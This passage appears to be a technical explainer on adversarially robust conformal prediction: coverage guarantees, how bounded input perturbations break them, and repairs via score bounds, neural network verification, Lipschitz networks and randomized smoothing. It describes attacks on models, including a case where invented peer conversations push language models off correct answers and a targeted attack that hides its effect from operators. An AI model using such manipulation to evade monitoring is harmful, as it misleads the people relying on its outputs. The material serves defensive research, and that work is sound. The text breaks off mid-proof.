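# Adversarially robust conformal prediction: coverage under bounded input perturbations, its cost, and its limits against provers that write free-form arguments

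## What does conformal prediction promise, and how does a small change to the input break it?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's output into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often such sets contain the right one. An image classifier normally returns one label, or a list of labels with probabilities that can be badly wrong. A conformal procedure built on the same classifier returns a set such as {wolf, husky}. The user chooses a rate, such as 90%, and over many images the sets contain the true label at least that often. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s, according to the history in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

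Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds for any model and any data distribution, provided that new inputs resemble the labelled examples used to calibrate the method. An adversary who alters the inputs breaks this condition. Adversarially robust conformal prediction is designed to preserve the guarantee for every alteration up to a stated size. Most of the research concerns images with slightly altered pixels. A harder case is a model that judges written arguments, where the adversary can write any text.

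### The split procedure

Most users run split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents as a short recipe.

1. Fit a model on training data and then leave it alone.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly the candidate label y fits the input x according to the model. High means a poor fit. The simplest choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
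3. Take n labelled examples that the model never saw in training, the calibration set, and score each one with its true label. Sort the n scores and take as the threshold q the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, try every possible label and keep those that score no higher than q. In symbols, C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }.

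With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.58. The set then includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.42. A photograph that gets 0.95 for wolf yields {wolf}, and one that gets 0.50 for wolf and 0.44 for husky yields {wolf, husky}. If no label reaches 0.42, the set is empty, which the method allows.

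The "+ 1" counts the test example itself. With 100 calibration examples, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, because the 90th would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%. With 8 examples and the same error rate, the threshold would have to be the 9th smallest of 8 scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is set to infinity and the procedure returns the trivial set, which contains every label.

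### Why the count comes out right

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the test example to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent, which is why the theory assumes only exchangeability.

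The 99 calibration scores and the unknown score of the test input with its true label make 100 scores. The same function produces all of them from exchangeable examples, so the scores are exchangeable too, and (ignoring ties) the test score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set includes the true label exactly when the test score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which is the same as ranking among the lowest 90 of the 100. The probability of this is 90/100. For n calibration scores, it is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α and, without ties, exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

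This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of pure noise give valid sets, though these are random sets of labels, large enough to reach the target coverage. A bad model makes the sets less efficient, meaning larger and less informative. The calibration examples must stay out of training because a model tends to fit its own training data too well. Scores on those data run low, so a threshold taken from them would be too strict for new inputs. Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data by refitting the model for every candidate label, which takes more computation than most users of deep networks would accept.

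### What "marginal" leaves out

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over random draws of the calibration set and the test input. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which one group of people makes up 90% of the population and another makes up 10%. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for the first group and never for the second have 90% coverage. The guarantee allows this, and no method can guarantee coverage for each particular input without further assumptions about the data.

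The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a deployer usually calibrates only once. For independent data without ties, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a known Beta distribution. With 99 examples and a 90% target, its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so roughly one calibration set in ten gives coverage of 86% or lower. With 1,000 examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. These fluctuations are small compared with what an attacker can do, but they mean that "90%" describes the procedure's average coverage, not necessarily the coverage of any one deployed system.

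### Two standard scores

One minus the predicted probability is the score in most of the robustness literature, under the names HPS and LAC. Its main rival is the adaptive cumulative score, APS, which Romano and colleagues proposed in 2020. To compute it, rank the labels from most to least probable and add up the probabilities from the top down to the candidate. If a model gives four labels 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the third label scores 0.85 by the simple rule and 0.95 by the cumulative one. The usual formal version counts only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability:

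s(x, y) = (total probability of all labels more probable than y) + u × (probability of y), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

The simple score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones more often than necessary. The cumulative score spreads the errors more evenly but gives larger sets. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

### An adversary at test time

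Suppose an adversary interferes after calibration on clean data has fixed the threshold q. The adversary takes a clean test input x with true label y and replaces it with an input x′ from a perturbation set around x. For images, this set is usually a ball of radius r, which contains every x′ whose Euclidean distance from x is at most r when each image is treated as a list of pixel values. The label is still y, since a photograph of a wolf with slightly altered pixels still shows a wolf.

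The counting argument fails because ninety-nine of the hundred scores come from untouched inputs, while the last comes from an input that an adversary chose to make that score large. Its rank is therefore no longer uniform. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives this loss of exchangeability as the reason standard guarantees do not carry over. The drop in coverage depends only on how many scores the adversary can push above q. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) expresses coverage under attack as the distribution function of the attacked scores, evaluated at the clean threshold. If the attack drives the probability of the true label to nearly zero on every input, coverage goes to zero too.

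Robust coverage is the property that would survive this. A set-valued rule Cᵣ has it at radius r if

P[ Y ∈ Cᵣ(X′) ] ≥ 1 − α for every X′ that always lies within distance r of X,

where the clean pair (X, Y) is exchangeable with the calibration examples. This is the definition in Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. The altered input X′ may depend on anything, including the true label and the calibration set, so the definition allows for an attacker who knows the model, the threshold and the answer. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, put the "for every" inside the probability: a clean example counts as a success only if its label stays in the set for all x′ in the ball. When the input alone determines the set, the two versions come to the same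 thing, because the worst attacker finds the breaking x′ wherever one exists. They can come apart when the set involves a random draw of its own, such as the u in the cumulative score. It then matters whether the attacker moves before or after the draw, and Zargarbashi and colleagues call the "for all" version vague in that case.

Robust coverage is still marginal, meaning that it averages over clean examples, so the two-group problem remains. The trivial set of all labels also satisfies the robust guarantee at any radius, so evaluating a robust method requires measuring the size of its sets as well as checking their validity.

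### How far coverage falls

Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, measured the damage on three standard collections of labelled images. They used residual networks (a common type of image classifier) fitted to clean data. For CIFAR10 and ImageNet they took ready-trained networks that Cohen and colleagues had published in 2019, and for CIFAR100 they trained their own. They split the held-out images evenly into calibration and test halves, 50 times over at random. They then attacked every test image with projected gradient descent. This attack uses full knowledge of the network. It takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the model's error and pulls the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. With the simple score and a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction gave these results:

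| Dataset | Labels | Radius r | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 0.125 | 89.94% | 26.70% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 0.125 | 71.03% | 12.19% | 29.24% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.25 | 75.69% | 19.59% | 38.02% |

These radii allow only tiny changes to an image. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 numbers. If they are scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a distance of 0.125 evenly over them moves each by about 0.002, a little more than half a step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. On ImageNet, an evenly spread change moves each number by about a sixth of a step. Real attacks concentrate the change where it does the most harm, but people still can't see it.

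The accuracy columns help explain the coverage column. On CIFAR10 under attack, the sets contained the true label barely more often than the model's top guess was correct. This is probably because a classifier that is right 90% of the time needs little more than its top label to reach a 90% target, so an attack that flips the top label also makes the set miss the true one. For VGG-19, a second network in the same study, coverage on CIFAR10 under attack fell to about 30%, well below its accuracy of 54.96%. Coverage can fall below accuracy because a model with 93% clean accuracy can meet a 90% target with a threshold so strict that it excludes some correct top guesses. An attack that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label but keeps it ranked first could then leave the set empty.

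These figures come from one attack, so worst-case coverage within the same balls can only be equal or lower. Gendler and colleagues also proposed a lower bound on the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction under attack. Massena and colleagues later found a mistake in its proof, which they describe as a form of overfitting. The formula computes the guaranteed level from the same calibration scores that the guarantee is about. Their own bound uses an additional set of held-out examples. The error affects only the lower bound, not Gendler and colleagues' main theorem, which restores coverage by allowing for the largest possible change in the score.

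Those experiments date from 2022 and used networks that were already old, but the effect persists in language models. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models answering multiple-choice questions alone, then showed each model the same questions with an invented conversation in which several other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. In one run, the conversation removed the correct answer from the prediction set on 19.8% of items and added it on 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points that matches the measured drop. With the cumulative score, coverage did not collapse in the group of questions they examined most closely, but only because the sets held an average of 4.0 of the 4 options and so almost always included the correct answer.

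Hu and Su also show how an attacker can exploit a guarantee that is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average across all questions. When the attacker targeted only the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident, which can be identified without an answer key, coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Coverage over all questions fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. An operator who watched only the overall figure could easily mistake that drop for chance variation from a small calibration set.

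### Three assumptions behind the ball

The definition of robust coverage takes three things for granted.

The proofs assume that every altered input X′ was made from a clean input X, which came from the same source as the calibration data. The exchangeability argument applies to X, and the proofs compare the score of X′ with the score of X, which is never observed. Gendler and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that their sets may lose coverage if the clean examples are not exchangeable. If an adversary composes an input from scratch instead of altering a natural example, there is no X to which the argument can apply.

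The guarantee assumes that the perturbation radius r is known. A set built for r = 0.125 has no guarantee at r = 0.2, and the same ethics statement lists knowledge of the bound as a condition. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) drops this assumption and treats the strength of the test-time attack as unknown. It concludes that nobody can then hit the target coverage exactly, and instead aims to keep coverage within a band, for example 87% to 93% around a target of 90%, over a range of attack strengths. The width of that range is fixed for a given model and tolerance, so attacking the calibration data more strongly shifts the range toward stronger attacks without widening it.

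The formula uses the same label Y for both X and X′, so it treats the change as preserving the label. Hardly anyone would dispute this for invisible changes to pixels. But if an edit turns a handwritten 3 into an 8, the correct label changes, and a set containing only "3" would mislead the reader while still counting as a success under the definition.

The language-model experiment of Hu and Su meets two of these three assumptions. Each question has a clean version, which the model answers alone, and the correct option stays the same whatever the invented peers write. The third assumption fails because no radius bounds the peers' messages. Hu and Su treat the messages as context rather than as part of the input, so by their accounting the attacker moved the input by a distance of zero.

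## How does bounding the worst-case score restore coverage?

If an attacker can raise the true label's score by at most a known amount M, the defender can restore coverage by raising the threshold from q to q + M. The clean input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so its true label scores at most q with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, it scores at most q + M after the attack and stays in the prediction set. The set therefore contains the true label after the attack with probability at least 1 − α.

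This argument holds whatever caused the score to change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies it to controllers, the programs that steer a machine, where the scores shift because an update has changed the control policy. M may depend on the calibration data. The ordinary guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, but the paper also states a version that holds with a chosen confidence for a single set. With 1,000 independent calibration scores and a 90% target, the ordinary threshold is the 901st smallest score. To be 95% sure that a single calibration set gives at least 90% coverage, the paper's formula uses the 939th smallest score plus M.

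A single M for all inputs has to be large enough for the most fragile one. Many methods therefore bound the score separately around each input, either at test time or during calibration.

### Lowering the scores at test time

The defender receives an input x′ and doesn't know the clean input x behind it. For each label y, the defender looks at every input that could have been the clean one and finds the lowest score that y gets on any of them. Write s↓(x′, y) for this lowest score, or for any number that is certainly no higher. The threshold q stays as ordinary calibration set it, and the robust set is

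Cᵣ(x′) = { y : s↓(x′, y) ≤ q }.

The proof takes three steps. The real clean input X is one of the candidates, so s↓(X′, Y) ≤ s(X, Y). Whenever s(X, Y) ≤ q, it follows that s↓(X′, Y) ≤ q, and the set includes Y. Hence

P[ Y ∈ Cᵣ(X′) ] ≥ P[ s(X, Y) ≤ q ] ≥ 1 − α.

Whether s(X, Y) ≤ q depends only on the clean example and the calibration set, so the attacker's choice of X′ can't affect it, whatever the attacker knows.

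The same comparison works for wrong labels, so the robust set for the attacked input contains the ordinary set for the clean one. Zargarbashi and colleagues identify this containment as the reasoning behind almost all robust methods that use random noise. It also makes robust sets larger, because the defender has to keep every label that an ordinary set would include for any of the candidate inputs, although only one of them is the actual clean input.

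### Raising the threshold during calibration

Alternatively, the defender can account for the worst case during calibration by finding, for each calibration example, the highest score that its true label can reach anywhere in the ball around the input. The threshold q↑ is the k-th smallest of these worst-case scores, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. At test time, the defender scores the received input x′ as usual and keeps every label y with s(x′, y) ≤ q↑.

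*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) proves coverage for both procedures. For the calibration-time proof, let Tᵢ be the worst-case score of calibration example i, and let T be the worst-case score of the clean test input X with its true label. We can't compute T, because we see neither X nor the label, but the proof only uses how T ranks among the Tᵢ. The same function produces T and all the Tᵢ from exchangeable examples, so the rank argument of ordinary conformal prediction applies, and T is at most the threshold, the k-th smallest Tᵢ, with probability at least 1 − α. The attacked input lies in the ball around X, so its true label scores at most T and therefore passes the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

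If the defender knows only upper bounds on the Tᵢ, using them raises the threshold further, and coverage still holds. The bounds don't have to be equally tight for every example, so the defender can spend more computing time on some images than on others.

The calibration-time procedure lacks the containment property. Suppose an attack can raise most images' scores by 0.05 but one fragile image's score from 0.50 to 0.80. With q = 0.58 and q↑ = 0.63, the prediction set for the attacked image excludes the true label, although the clean set included it. Coverage still holds on average, because fragile images also appear in the calibration set and affect the threshold in proportion to how common they are.

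The test-time procedure needs a bound for every label of every new input, which on ImageNet means a thousand bounds per photograph. The calibration-time procedure needs only one bound per calibration example, for the true label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, recommend the calibration-time procedure for this reason. However, the test-time procedure lets a defender change r from one input to the next, whereas a calibration-time threshold is valid only up to the radius it was computed for.

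Score bounds can also protect the calibration data. An attacker who alters up to k calibration inputs will try to lower the threshold so that it excludes more true labels. In the same 2024 paper, Zargarbashi and colleagues compute the highest threshold that undoing up to k such alterations could produce. That threshold is at least as high as the clean one. To guard against attacks on both calibration and test inputs, a defender can compare this threshold with the lowest reachable test scores.

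### Which inputs the defender has to search

The two procedures search different sets. During calibration the defender holds a clean input and searches the ball around it, which contains everything the attacker could make of it. At test time the defender holds the attacker's product and has to search backwards. The right set is the inverse ball

B⁻¹(x′) = { x : x′ ∈ B(x) },

which contains every input from which x′ could have come.

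For a ball defined by distance, the two sets are the same, because if x′ lies within r of x, then x lies within r of x′. They differ when the attacker can make more changes in one direction than in the other. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) gives the example of binary data, where the attacker may turn up to a given number of zeros into ones and up to another number of ones into zeros. To get back to the clean input, the defender has to swap the two limits.

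Inserting tokens, the word fragments that language models read, is a more extreme case. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that the inverse of insertion is deletion. Suppose an attacker may insert up to two tokens and the defender receives a text of twelve. The clean text had ten, eleven or twelve tokens. A defender who searched the ball around the received text would try texts of twelve, thirteen and fourteen tokens and would miss every clean text that the attacker had changed. The step s↓(X′, Y) ≤ s(X, Y) would then be unjustified.

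Relative budgets also break the symmetry slightly. If an attacker can change a sensor reading by up to 5% of its clean value, a received reading of 100 could have come from a clean value between 95.2 and 105.3, rather than between 95 and 105.

### An example with three labels

The earlier photograph of a wolf got a confidence of 0.50 for wolf and 0.44 for husky, and the only other label is fox. The threshold is q = 0.58. Suppose no attack within the ball can change the confidence in any label by more than 0.15.

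| Label | Confidence, clean | Score, clean | Confidence, attacked | Score, attacked | Lowest possible clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf (true) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| husky | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| fox | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Ordinary conformal prediction returned {wolf, husky} for the clean photograph but returns only {husky} for the attacked one, because the wolf score of 0.64 is above the threshold of 0.58. The test-time procedure compares the last column with the same threshold and returns {wolf, husky} again. The calibration-time procedure adds 0.15 to every calibration score, which raises the threshold to 0.73, and also returns {wolf, husky} when it compares the attacked scores with this new threshold. The two procedures agree because the bound here is the same for every input. They can disagree when the bound varies from image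 to image.

Suppose the attacker has the same power but the defender can prove only a limit of 0.35. The lowest score for fox becomes 0.57, which is under the threshold, so the defender has to return all three labels. Coverage is still valid, but the set is uninformative. A loose bound makes prediction sets larger but never invalidates coverage, so most work in this field is on tightening bounds.

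### Bounds from neural network verification

When the score is one minus the model's probability for a label, bounding the score means bounding one output of the network. If the probability of wolf can't exceed 0.51 anywhere in the ball, the score for wolf can't fall below 0.49. Neural network verifiers compute such limits from the network's weights. Jeary and colleagues were the first to use these verifiers for robust conformal prediction. Their VRCP-I method runs the verifier on each test input at inference time, and VRCP-C runs it on the calibration examples.

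A complete verifier finds the exact highest and lowest output over the ball, which can take a very long time. An incomplete verifier finds bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true range but may be wider. Either kind works, because the proofs require only that the bounds contain the true range.

The simplest incomplete method propagates intervals. It starts with a range for each pixel and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. This is fast, but it ignores how neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third computes their difference. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate with depth.

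CROWN, one of the two verifiers in the VRCP experiments, replaces the intervals with linear formulas. It bounds each neuron from above and below by a linear function of the previous layer, then substitutes backwards until the bounds depend only on the input. In the subtraction example, the two copies of u cancel and the bound is exactly 0. CROWN also has to bound the nonlinear step inside each neuron, often the ReLU function max(0, z), with straight lines. If z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, it uses the line (z + 1)/2 as an upper bound and a line through zero, with a slope between 0 and 1, as a lower bound. The gap between the two lines makes the bounds loose.

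α-CROWN, the second verifier that Jeary and colleagues used, narrows the gap by adjusting the slopes with gradient ascent. They call it a branch-and-bound algorithm, but its developers describe branch and bound as a separate technique added on top of it, in an account reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, such as z below zero and z above zero. Within each case the ReLU is exactly a straight line, so the bounds tighten, and the verifier reports the worst result over all cases. Each further split can double the number of cases.

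The shape of the ball affects the maximum that the verifier computes for a linear formula. For a formula w·x + c and a ball of radius r around x₀, the maximum is w·x₀ + c plus r times a measure of the size of w. For Euclidean distance, that measure is the length of w. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to r, the measure is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and if r limits the total of all the changes, it is the largest absolute coefficient. VRCP therefore covers all three kinds of limit, whereas the smoothing methods that Jeary and colleagues compared it with covered only the Euclidean one.

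VRCP also extends to regression, where the answer is a number and nobody can test every candidate in turn. Jeary and colleagues start from two networks that predict a low and a high quantile of the answer, for example the 5% and 95% points. The score of a value y is

s(x, y) = max{ low(x) − y, y − high(x) },

which says how far y lies outside the predicted interval and is negative when y lies inside. The ordinary conformal answer is the interval from low(x) − q to high(x) + q. At test time, VRCP-I replaces low(x) with its smallest possible value over the ball and high(x) with its largest. If the networks predict 2.0 and 3.0 and q is 0.1, the ordinary interval runs from 1.9 to 3.1. If the verifier finds that the low prediction could fall to 1.8 and the high one could rise to 3.3, the robust interval runs from 1.7 to 3.4. VRCP-C keeps the ordinary predictions but calibrates q on worst-case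 scores. Jeary and colleagues tested both on predictions of the total reward that simulated agents would collect from a given starting position.

The main limit is the size of the network. Jeary and colleagues used small and medium-sized image classifiers, and they warn that on large networks complete verifiers would take too long and incomplete ones would give bounds too loose to use. Verifiers have improved since, but the July 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on still used modest networks for its standard image tasks. Its CIFAR-100 classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Its vision transformers, which use the architecture behind today's language models, had about 70,000 parameters in two or three layers, because the team that proposed them had shrunk them to make verification feasible. Parameter count alone can be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.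 The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks alter only a single pixel, and some networks with more than 60 million parameters have five inputs or fewer.

Conformal prediction makes a verifier's job easier because the test-time procedure only requires checking whether a label's score can be as low as q, not finding its exact lowest score. This is a yes-or-no question, like those in the competition, so the verifier can stop as soon as it has an answer. If it runs out of time, the defender includes the label, which preserves coverage.

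A faulty verifier, however, would void the guarantee. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They also note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run on rounded numbers, so results very close to a decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. For larger networks, one entrant, NNV, offers a method based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. The proofs above assume a bound that holds with certainty, so a probabilistic one can't simply replace it.

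### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Instead of analysing a finished network, an engineer can build one whose sensitivity is known from the start. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L × d. Massena and colleagues use a network with constant Lₙ and a score that changes by at most Lₛ per unit of network output. No attack of size r can then change any score by more than

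M = Lₙ × Lₛ × r.

Here M is the same for all inputs, as in the simplest version of the argument. Adding M to every calibration score raises the threshold by exactly M, so the test-time and calibration-time procedures give identical sets, and each requires at most one addition.

Their score passes the network's raw output for a label, f(x)ᵧ, through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

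s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid( (f(x)ᵧ − b)/T ),

where b and T are constants that the user picks. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so Lₛ = 1/(4T). With Lₙ = 1, T = 0.05 and r = 0.03, M comes to 0.15, the figure in the wolf example.

Massena and colleagues get a tighter bound without extra computation by applying the limit before the sigmoid instead of after it. The raw output can rise by at most 0.03, and the sigmoid is nearly flat for labels with very low confidence. The attacked photograph has a confidence of 0.08 for fox, so the clean value can't have been above 0.14, and the lowest possible score is 0.86 instead of 0.77. The more common softmax function turns all the raw outputs into probabilities together, so its bound has to cover the case where one label's output rises by the full amount while all the others fall by the full amount. This is probably why the sigmoid score gave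 smaller robust sets on CIFAR-10 (1.72 labels on average, against 2.38), although its ordinary sets were slightly larger.

It is hard to get an Lₙ that is both small and valid. Computing the exact constant of an existing network is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually one that is far too loose. For example, suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem because they preserve every distance. If all layers are orthogonal, each has a constant of 1, and the product is tight or close to it. Engineers therefore train networks whose weights must stay orthogonal or nearly so. After training,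 they can usually export the result as a standard network that runs at normal speed.

However, the method no longer works with every model. The owner has to train a special network, and such networks have tended to be small and less accurate than ordinary ones. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from more. Their design reaches one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and keeps improving with size. They measured how often the top label is provably correct, not the size of prediction sets, but the conformal method also depends on a tight Lipschitz constant.

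LipNeXt does not use attention, the operation by which transformers relate the parts of an input to each other. Standard attention multiplies one function of the input by another, so its sensitivity grows with the input and no single constant bounds it for all inputs. *CertViT* (2023) modified pre-trained vision transformers by replacing their attention with a kind that has a Lipschitz bound. The guarantee of Massena and colleagues also applies only to Euclidean distance. An attacker who may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 image by up to r can make a total Euclidean change of at most about 55r. The guarantee can in principle cover this attacker, but a radius 55 times larger would usually produce trivial sets.

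Verification thus suits existing networks that are fairly small, and it can handle several kinds of budget. Lipschitz design can work on much larger networks, but only if they were trained for it, and it mainly handles Euclidean budgets. Both need access to the weights. When a large model can only be queried, methods based on random noise can provide the bound using only the model's outputs.

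## How does random noise supply a bound for any model?

Randomized smoothing changes the score without changing the network. The defender adds random noise to an image many times and averages the scores of the noisy copies, instead of scoring the image once. An attack that would drastically change a single score shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the average changes only a little. The bound on this change depends on the size of the attack and the amount of noise, but not on the model, so it holds for networks of any size or design.

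### How far an attack can move an average

The smoothed score of a label y is

s̄(x, y) = E[ s(x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the noise δ, which adds an independent normal draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every pixel. The original score s has to lie between 0 and 1, as both standard scores do.

Suppose a label has smoothed score p on the clean image x, and an attacker moves the image a distance r to x′. The smoothed score at x′ can be no higher than under the least favourable score function, which averages p over the noise around x and as much as possible over the noise around x′. This function equals 1 where the ratio of the noise density around x′ to the density around x is highest, and 0 everywhere else. If the noise is normal with the same width around both points, this ratio rises steadily in the direction from x to x′, so the points with score 1 all lie on one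 side of a flat boundary.

The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.84. A share p of the cloud around x lies on the scoring side if x sits Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations inside the boundary. The attack moves the centre another r/σ standard deviations inwards. The share then becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), and no other score function can give more. Hence

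s̄(x′, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹( s̄(x, y) ) + r/σ ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides shows that the attack can raise Φ⁻¹(s̄) by at most r/σ. Swapping x and x′ shows that it can lower Φ⁻¹(s̄) by at most the same amount.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves the result by bounding a slope. Where the smoothed score equals p, its slope in any direction is at most 1/σ times the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is one divided by that same height. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹ applied to the smoothed score is the product of these two slopes, so the heights cancel and it is at most 1/σ.

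They also prove a simpler bound that doesn't use the transform. The smoothed score itself changes by at most about 0.8 × r/σ. With r/σ = 0.5, this bound allows a score of 0.80 to rise to 1.20, which doesn't help the defender because no score exceeds 1. With the transform, the bound is 0.91. The transform also gives a much tighter bound for scores near 0 or 1. A score of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.03, while a score of 0.50 can rise to 0.69.

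Only the noise along the direction of the attack helps hide it. On CIFAR10, a common choice is an attack length of r = 0.125 and a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise vector typically has a length of about 14, more than a hundred times that of the attack. Along any single direction, though, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25, twice the attack's length. The defender therefore has to add easily visible noise to protect against imperceptible changes.

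### Randomly smoothed conformal prediction

Gendler and colleagues used this bound to build Randomly Smoothed Conformal Prediction (RSCP), the first method for adversarially robust conformal prediction. The defender computes Φ⁻¹(s̄) for every calibration example, takes the usual threshold from these values and adds r/σ to it. Coverage follows from the general proof, with r/σ as the constant M, because r/σ is the same for every input.

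Because Φ⁻¹ is an increasing function, the defender can also work with the smoothed scores directly. If ordinary calibration on smoothed scores gives a threshold q, RSCP keeps every label with

s̄(x′, y) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ ).

If q = 0.80 and r/σ = 0.5, the robust threshold is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.80) + 0.5) ≈ Φ(0.84 + 0.5) ≈ 0.91. When the score is one minus the probability, an ordinary set includes every label whose average probability over the noisy copies is at least 0.20, and the robust set includes every label whose average is at least 0.09.

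The guarantee holds for any σ, but σ affects the size of the sets. More noise makes r/σ smaller, so the threshold rises less, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Gendler and colleagues found that σ = 2r worked well, which gives the ratio of 0.5. On CIFAR100, the sets were larger with either more or less noise.

Although the method is valid for any model, Gendler and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on clean images often gives large, uninformative sets because it performs badly on noisy copies. They therefore used networks trained on images with the same amount of noise as those copies. A defender who can't retrain the model can put a denoising network in front of it, since the bound also applies to the two networks combined.

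In the experiments, most of the protection against actual attacks came before the threshold was raised. With smoothed scores and an ordinary threshold, coverage under attack was 86.8% on CIFAR10, 87.1% on CIFAR100 and 88.1% on ImageNet, while unsmoothed scores gave 27% to 38%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the smoothed versions used networks trained on noise and faced a different attack designed for smoothed classifiers. Adding r/σ to the threshold raised coverage to slightly above the 90% target.

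### An estimate in place of the average

The proof applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a neural network. RSCP estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, 256 on the CIFAR datasets and 64 on ImageNet because of limited memory. Gendler and colleagues found that using more than 256 copies barely changed the results, and they left bounding the estimation error to future work.

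Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, point out that without such an error bound the guarantee doesn't hold for the method as people run it. The bound of r/σ applies to exact averages, and two estimates can differ by more because each has its own sampling error. They agree that RSCP works well empirically, but argue that a method promoted for its proof should have one that covers the actual computation.

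Researchers who use randomized smoothing usually address this by putting a confidence interval around each estimate. That is harder in conformal prediction because the threshold depends on all the calibration scores. Yan and colleagues consider 10,000 calibration examples whose intervals each hold with probability 99.9%. If the errors are independent, the probability that all the intervals hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%.

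The defender could require much more confidence for each example. If each interval has a one in ten million chance of failing, all 10,000 hold together with probability at least 99.9%. With 256 noisy copies, a standard formula then gives each estimate a margin of 0.177 instead of 0.116. The margin is considerably wider but still usable, and a later method uses this approach. Yan and colleagues found a way to avoid bounding the calibration errors.

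### The RSCP+ correction

RSCP+ uses the estimate itself as the score. This estimate, ŝ(x, y), is the average over N noisy copies of x, computed in the same way for every example with fresh noise each time. The estimates for the calibration examples and the clean test image are therefore exchangeable, so ordinary conformal prediction works on them however inaccurate they are. The adaptive score also contains a random draw, and its coverage guarantee holds for the same reason.

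Sampling error still matters at two points, both involving only the test example, because the bound on the attack connects exact averages. Hoeffding's inequality says that an average of N independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by more than

b = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

with probability at most β. It gives the same limit for falling short by more than b. The proof then links the threshold to the attacked image in four steps, where X is the clean image, X′ the attacked one and Y the true label.

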